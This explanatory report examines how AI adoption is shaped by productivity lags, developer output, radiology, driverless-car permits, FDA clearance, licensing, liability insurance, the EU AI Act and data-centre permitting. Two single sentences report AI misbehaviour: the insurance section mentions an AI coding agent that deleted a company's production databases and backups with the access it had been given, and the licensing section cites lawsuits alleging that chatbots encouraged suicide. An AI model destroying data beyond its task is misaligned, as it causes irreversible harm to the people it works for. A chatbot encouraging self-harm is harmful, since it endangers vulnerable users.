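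The J-curve can also be used to excuse a failing project, because a company that wastes two years on a useless system has the same early figures as the company in the table. The difference shows only in the third year. There is some direct evidence of the dip, however. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that took up AI between 2017 and 2021 became less productive at first, with the largest losses at older firms. Most of that AI was older than today's language models.

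### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. Researchers can copy a new method within weeks. Turning it into an application takes longer, because developers often discover problems only when customers use it. Adoption then depends on how fast people, companies and institutions change their habits and rules.

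They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that the medical-records company Epic sold to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A hospital that had relied on Epic's own results would have discovered this while using the program in patient care.

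The two expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't think a disappointing new model supports their case or a breakthrough refutes it. They explained this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), after many readers took the essay as a prediction that AI would stop improving. They also split adoption into two steps. Individual users have to learn what a product is good for, and organisations and laws may have to change as well.

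Changes that need many people to agree are the least predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while the slow parts depend on regulation or other people.

Their other main clarification is that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but access alone doesn't show how many use it, or for what. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. According to figures that Altman posted in August 2025, that was the share among free users, while among Plus subscribers it was 7 per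 cent. Within days of OpenAI making ChatGPT pick the model automatically, the shares rose to 7 and 24 per cent. Changing a menu is much easier than changing how a hospital works, but the example shows that developers can fix some causes of low use quickly.

The thesis is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, and they decline to describe the world of 2035. Their belief that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, where better AI cannot remove them, is the part easiest to check against evidence. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. A critic could add that AI might also do some of the reorganising.

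### How many companies use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share rose to about 18 per cent. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so a graph that joins the two series gives a false impression of sudden growth. On the new question, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

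This is steady growth from a low level. The survey gives a corner shop the same weight as a company with 50,000 employees, so the share of people who work for a business that uses AI is higher. It also counts a business as a user whether it has rebuilt its whole operation or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot.

Large companies have gone further. The consulting firm McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. Agents are systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These figures come from managers surveyed by a firm that sells advice on AI, and many companies do not carefully calculate AI's effect on profit. Rising use with no increase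 in the share reporting a profit effect would fit the early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit a technology that many companies have bought without much benefit. Another year or two of the same survey should help to separate these explanations.

### More code, but not many more releases

Software development shows in detail where the extra output goes, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each step. A developer writes lines of code and saves related changes together as a commit. The developer then submits one or more commits as a pull request, so that colleagues can review the changes before they become part of the product. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release for users.

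Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then compared how the output of each had changed from its own earlier average. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, in per cent. (Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

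| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents supervised by the developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

The well-known comparison between 180 per cent more coding and 30 per cent more releases comes from the last column. That column adds up results for different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022 and the others in 2025. Its total for releases also leaves out agents working alone, which cannot issue releases. Leaving them out of the commits as well gives a rise of about 145 per cent, still almost five times the rise in releases.

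People may start using a new tool just as they enter a busy period, when they would produce more anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two coding products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 per cent, so busy periods could explain only part of the result for AI tools.

Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

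[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ how easily extra output from the earlier stage can make up for scarce human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose θ is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and fit them together.

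The estimate of σ comes from fitting this model to the pattern in the table, so it can't also prove that human effort causes the pattern. AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the first row. Some releases may also have come after the study's 30 weeks. The researchers saw only public projects and had no direct measure of quality. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, they found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during the apps' first three months. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had yet to find them.

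He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one software company. In June 2025 its technology chief gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they completed. The company paid for AI tools and set no limits on their use. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers had started using AI at different times, the researchers could measure how each one's output changed after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

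Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI contributed a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of that gain built up with use. The size of AI's contribution remains in doubt because developers chose when to start using it, and two alternative methods gave much smaller and less certain effects. Pull requests also got longer, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into more of them to hit the target.

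Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

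According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), other companies have the same problem and disagree about the remedy. Some insist that a person be responsible for every change. StrongDM, a software company, instructs AI agents that humans must not review code. This removes the bottleneck by redesigning the process, much as factory owners did when they took down the shafts. It is safe only if automated checks catch the errors human reviewers would have caught.

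Old code, like old factories, may also limit how much an organisation gains from new technology. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference.

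The two studies don't settle why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with experience of the tools, but they couldn't separate this from the release of better models in the same months. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks stayed roughly level for months, then rose sharply when a better model came out. This suggests that the technology mattered more than learning. If that is right, part of what looks like slow organisational change is users waiting for a tool that is good enough.

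### Radiologists and the machines that read scans

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, most heavily in radiology and cardiology. It also employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

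Mayo is a rich institution that attracts patients from around the world, so the 55 per cent figure can't be generalised to the whole profession. But American radiologists in general remained in demand and well paid, and there are several explanations.

Most of the tools are narrow. One of Mayo's measures the volume of a kidney, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes, but it can't help diagnose a broken wrist. Tools may also work less well outside the hospital that supplied their training data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays did worse on images from a different hospital. Similar software could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, so the pneumonia system may have relied on clues about the hospital as well as signs of disease.

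A study of three hospitals in Vancouver, published in 2013, found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, carrying out procedures and teaching. If AI did all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.64). Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless demand grew by more than 56 per cent.

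When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans much faster. Deena Mousa notes in a 2025 essay for the magazine Works in Progress that the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Faster and cheaper scans were probably part of the reason, along with better machines and an ageing population.

Law and liability also keep radiologists employed, and would do so even if the other explanations no longer applied. Regulators have approved nearly all these tools to assist a doctor, and hospitals want a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis. A general model that could read any scan would solve the problem of narrow tools, but it would still not have a licence to practise medicine.

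A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows how much a hospital can gain by changing its process instead of adding a tool to it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. Kristina Lång and colleagues had AI score the risk in each image, then sent only the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. In results published in 2023 and covering about 80,000 women, this cut the number of readings by 44 per cent and found at least as many cancers as the usual process.

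## Laws, permits and liability

Even in the Swedish trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram. A hospital that wanted the program to read some mammograms alone would need to know that the program was accurate, whether the law allowed this, and who would pay if the program missed a cancer.

Law changes the cost of bringing a new technology into use in four ways. If a product needs approval before sale, its maker has to prove that it is safe before earning anything from it, which adds a fixed cost and a delay. Licensing rules require a licensed person to do or check the work, which adds to the cost of every task for as long as the rules last. Liability law lets a company start selling at once, but the company may have to pay later if the product hurts someone. Permits for physical infrastructure, such as buildings and power lines, determine where and when a company can run its computers.

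### Driverless cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry travelled just over 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Volkswagen from Stanford University won the $2 million prize with a time of just under seven hours. The organisers had closed the course to pedestrians and ordinary traffic, so technology was the only limit.

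Google hired the leader of the Stanford team and in 2009 started its own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016. Money was plentiful for years. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2022 that the industry had spent about $100 billion. Waymo alone raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in early 2026. For most of this period, the limit was still technology, because the cars could handle ordinary streets but not enough of the rare situations.

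On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, and the employee at the wheel was watching a show on her phone. Arizona required no special permit for the tests, and its governor had invited Uber to run them there. After the crash, Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and in 2020 Uber handed its driverless unit to a rival, Aurora.

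California permits self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets a company test with a person at the wheel, then with nobody in the car, and then offer a commercial service. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A company has to describe the conditions its cars can handle, report crashes and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The application fees are a few thousand dollars, but completing the stages takes years. Waymo got its first DMV permit in September 2014 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour, in August 2023.

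Arizona had no process comparable to California's, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. California's rules therefore delayed the company by about three years at most, and probably by less, because San Francisco is harder to drive in than the suburbs of Phoenix.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, got the same permission as Waymo on the same day and lost it within eleven weeks. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of leaving out the dragging when it first described the crash. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that the company's staff had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned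 the dragging when the video failed.

Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every state, although only California had ordered it to. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise closed because its owner would not pay for the years it needed to recover from losing permission to operate.

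Waymo has expanded quickly since. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, it provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026, and has 15 markets. Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars. Waymo's costs are still a problem. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in California in September, but its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

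Waymo also reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo made these calculations itself, and the result depends on how it estimates the human rate, but small errors in that estimate could not explain such a large difference.

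The figures for deaths are less conclusive. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills fewer people than human drivers. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español, so it probably passed that distance in July 2026. But at least one of its cars had already been in a fatal crash, when a speeding driver hit it while it was stopped in traffic. A fleet with a death on its record needs more miles to show the same thing.

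If the injury figures are roughly right, keeping driverless cars out of a city leads to more injuries. Kalra and David Groves estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect. They assumed that the cars would improve faster with more of them on the road, and that an early crash would not turn the public or regulators against the technology.

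Both regulators and the technology itself limited where Waymo's driverless taxis could operate in late 2026. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV said that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

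In some cities Waymo has no permission to sell driverless rides. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxis in the state outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Boston councillors have considered requiring a person in every car. Waymo had planned to open in Washington in 2026. New York, Boston and Washington were not among the 14 cities it served in September, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Technology may be part of the reason, because the cars would face worse weather in the north-east, but Waymo could not sell driverless rides there without legal changes, however well its cars drove.

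### How regulators clear medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Such devices can reach the market by three routes. The table shows how many AI devices have taken each route (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*) and the fees for the year starting October 2026 (FDA, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*). The target times exclude the days a company spends answering the agency's questions.

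| Route | What the maker must show | AI devices | Standard fee | FDA's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | 1,553 | $28,653 | 90 days |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is safe and effective | 40 | $191,020 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Clinical evidence shows that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 | $636,732 | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel |

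A small business pays a quarter of each of these fees. Collecting the evidence usually costs far more than the fee, particularly for premarket approval, which often requires clinical trials.

The total rose from 1,451 devices in September 2025 to 1,614 in September 2026, of which 1,230 were for radiology. More than 96 per cent took the 510(k) route, which usually requires no new trial. For example, a program that finds bleeding in brain scans can be compared with an earlier program that does the same, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with a third.

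Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device on the market by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, but only three to trials that measured outcomes such as deaths, strokes or quality of life. They found the registrations mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that hospitals ran independently. An earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports of randomised trials for only six of the 691 devices cleared by 2023.

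Mesko found no device on the list that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might assess such devices. One idea is to test the system's knowledge and then check its performance in clinical use, similar to how doctors qualify. Until the agency chooses a method, the maker of a general diagnostic chatbot can't know what evidence to collect.

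This kind of uncertainty can delay new products and make them more expensive to develop. Ariel Stern found in a 2017 study that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to market waited about seven months longer for approval than the companies that followed it. She estimated that the delay added at least 7 per cent to the cost of development. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and publishing FDA guidelines on what makers should show shortened it.

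Easier approval can also encourage invention. The economist Parker Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved to less demanding approval routes. More companies entered, they produced more and better inventions, and deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase. Rogers suggests that the risk of being sued partly replaced regulation, because federal law shields makers from many lawsuits over devices with premarket approval but not over most devices cleared through 510(k). The FDA chose which types to move, presumably those it considered safest, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that gives medical advice.

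FDA clearance allows a company to sell a device but doesn't require anyone to buy it. American insurers generally pay for services that have a billing code, and by late 2024 only two machine-learning programs had a permanent one, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, first paid for clinical AI in 2018, when it covered a program that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that nearly 100,000 Medicare patients had received this analysis by 2023.

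Use among privately insured patients was much lower. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the records of about 16 million adults from 2018 to 2023 and found AI software bills for 8,272 of them, or about one in 1,900. Three-quarters of the bills were for one kind of heart analysis. Annual use grew from 335 services to 6,939. However, *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that more than 90 per cent of American health systems use AI in imaging. The two findings are compatible because billing records miss software that hospitals buy from their own budgets, and a health system counts towards the 90 per cent even if it has only one tool in one department.

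Abulibdeh and colleagues complain that insurers pay for cleared devices without asking for evidence that patients benefit. That may be true of the few devices with billing codes, but many others get no separate payment. According to the review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, American hospitals generally absorb the cost of AI that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy. Japan began paying extra for one such tool in 2024. To qualify, a maker needs approval and then strong evidence that the tool helps patients and is worth its cost. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan* describes providing this evidence as harder than getting approval.

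### Work reserved for licensed people

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments or write up notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Even a therapy chatbot that did well in trials would still be banned, because the law restricts who may provide therapy.

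Some evidence suggests that the ban may keep people from a treatment that could help them. In a trial that Michael Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders used a therapy chatbot or went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than among those who waited. The trial had only 210 participants, and staff read the chatbot's messages and stepped in when necessary. The Illinois law seems to prohibit even this supervised arrangement as a commercial service.

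Supporters of the Illinois ban can point to lawsuits alleging that general chatbots encouraged suicide. But the ban may have had little effect on those chatbots. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some companies had blocked their therapy apps in Illinois, while a general chatbot that didn't advertise therapy remained available. If people there switched from the therapy apps to the general chatbot, the law made them less safe, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

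Rules on who may practise law can leave room for AI. In early 2023 the American company DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant what to say in traffic court through an earpiece. Its chief executive said that state bar officials threatened him with prosecution, and the company dropped the plan. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. The firm charges as little as £2 for a letter asking a debtor to pay. Named solicitors are responsible for its work, clients approve each step, and the system is not allowed to suggest case law, an area where language models often invent sources.

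At that price a solicitor can't spend long on each letter. One of Garfield's founders checked everything at first and planned to check only samples later. Requiring someone to take responsibility for the work therefore costs much less than requiring a licensed person to do it, and the client still has somebody to complain to.

### Liability and insurance

Even if a company doesn't need approval to sell or use AI, it can be sued if the AI hurts someone. The injured person usually has to show that the product was defective or the company was careless, and that this caused the harm. A case can take years and nobody knows the cost in advance, so companies buy insurance, which replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed premium.

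Losing liability insurance can change a decision even when harm is unlikely. Suppose an AI system saves a small firm $20,000 a year but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million claim. If an insurer will cover the claim, the firm saves money as long as the premium is under $20,000 a year. Without insurance, the firm still has an expected saving of $15,000 a year after subtracting the expected loss of $5,000, but a single claim could bankrupt it, so a cautious owner may decide against the system.

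Until recently, most business insurance covered harm from AI because the policies didn't exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI, as the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, for claims arising from any use of AI by anyone, according to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, so they may not always enforce exclusions that could apply even to predictive text.

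Insurers have started to use the new generative AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August, a small number for a country with millions of insured businesses. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most of the affected businesses hadn't checked their cover. Businesses that haven't noticed an exclusion won't be discouraged by it from using AI, so the effect on adoption may appear only after some large claims go unpaid.

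Insurers that cover losses from computer attacks, by contrast, now often cover AI explicitly, but with low limits. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for break-ins by outsiders. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted a software company's production databases and backups using access the company had given it, so such a policy might not have paid.

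The biggest AI developers need much more cover than insurers will sell. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest developers' possible liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more. The head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, said that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". One reason is that thousands of businesses may use the same model. Insurers can spread the cost of unrelated accidents across their customers, but one fault in a popular model could bring claims from all its users at once.

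Specialist insurers, who profit if people believe them, argue that insurance can also help a product sell. Insurers often test an AI system before they cover it, so customers can take a policy as a sign that somebody with money at stake has examined the risk.

There is better evidence that liability can discourage invention. Around 1990, a wave of American lawsuits led large chemical companies to stop supplying materials to makers of medical implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. In 1998, Congress passed a law protecting the suppliers. AI developers could similarly refuse to supply makers of risky products, since a developer earns little from any one customer but might share liability for an injury.

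The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective products. Its new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless, and a court can presume the defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU also regulates AI directly through its AI Act of 2024, which combines approval before sale with later enforcement. Companies that sell systems for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, will have to document how they manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most will assess their own compliance. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a suitable quality management system would pay €193,000 to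 €330,000 to set one up. That expense would be minor for a large bank but might force a start-up to give up its first product.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. The main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. The delay saves companies money for now, but those designing hiring software today still have to guess what the final standards will require.

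The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025 developers of new models have had to provide technical documentation and a summary of their training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, 3 per cent would be about $390 million. (Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.)

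Supporters of the Act argue that people will use AI more if they trust it. The Act is too new to test this, but studies of American medical records provide some evidence. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in 2009 that state privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24 per cent, partly because the laws made it harder to share records with other hospitals. Idris Adjerid and colleagues later studied networks through which hospitals exchange records. Privacy laws alone reduced the number of networks. But among states that subsidised the networks, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase, and networks there reported less concern about privacy. This suggests that privacy protection can help a technology spread, at least when combined with subsidies.

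### Permits for data centres

A company that wants to build a data centre needs a connection to the electricity grid and usually permits for construction and for air pollution from its generators. The grid operator must be satisfied that the network can supply the site without failing other customers. In Texas, the developer of a large site pays at least $100,000 for the first study of the connection. Waiting for power after the site is finished can cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $38 billion. At 5.75 per cent, the rate on most of Anthropic's guaranteed debt, the interest alone would be about $180 million a month. Developers therefore try to be sure of the connection before they buy the chips.

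By August 2026 developers had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. That is more than five times the grid's record demand of about 85 gigawatts, set in 2023. Many of the requests were probably speculative, since a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. On 3 August the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection and stopped approvals until the audit was finished. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its first joint review of large projects.

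Abbott widened the halt on 21 September to include permits from the state's environmental agency, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). He also told regulators to make data centres, rather than households, pay for all the electrical infrastructure the centres need. New standards will require non-refundable payments, financial guarantees and long contracts with minimum bills. These requirements raise the price of a connection, but they may drive speculative requests out of the queue, which would help developers who intend to build.

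The environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits during the halt. After campaigners noticed this in October, it shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews in November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres affect their neighbours. It soon issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

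By then ERCOT had received answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects. It planned to report its full findings on 10 December, a week before the state's utility commission was to discuss them. Abbott had already lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centre approvals paused until the legislature passed stricter laws. She takes office in January, so a developer who gets a permit in December could face another halt a few weeks later.

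## Acceptance by users, workers and the public

People can decide for themselves whether to use a cheap product, even if their neighbours disapprove, but a vote or a union contract also binds the people who disagree with it. A Texan who voted for Hinojosa because of data centres, for example, could still use ChatGPT at home. A technology can therefore have hundreds of millions of users while a union contract keeps it out of a port or a vote keeps it out of a town.

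### How quickly people started using AI

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, track the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at work or elsewhere. It rose from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. (The figure first published for August 2024, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, was 39.4 per cent, so the method has apparently changed since.)

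In the third quarter of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, the share was 54.5 per cent. Bick and colleagues put the figure for personal computers at about 20 per cent three years after IBM's first model went on sale in 1981, and for the internet at about 30 per cent three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

Generative AI had an easier start than the personal computer or the internet. IBM's computer cost at least $1,565, and most early internet users needed a computer first. By 2022, most people who wanted to try ChatGPT already owned a device that could run it, and the basic version was free. The polling company Verasight (2026) estimates that AI has also spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s, but households had to buy a television set. These comparisons show how fast people will try a free product, but not how much they value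 it.

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026. Someone who asks one question a week counts as a weekly user, and many people use AI lightly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots, but only 24 per cent did so daily. A Gallup poll from the same month, reported by Tom's Hardware (2026), found that half of employees used AI at work and 13 per cent used it daily.

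The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 per cent have at least half. In the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, workers estimated that AI saved 2.2 per cent of all working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier. That is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job, though workers' own estimates may be too high.

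### Trust before and after a mistake

Regular users eventually see AI get something wrong. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied how people react to this in a 2015 paper on what they called algorithm aversion. In their first experiment, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make predictions and saw the true result after each one. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own. Most of those who had not watched the model chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had watched it did, even though it was more accurate than they were.

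Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite in 2019, and called it algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. All of them got the same number as advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

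weight of advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears advice of 170 and changes the guess to 160 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people.

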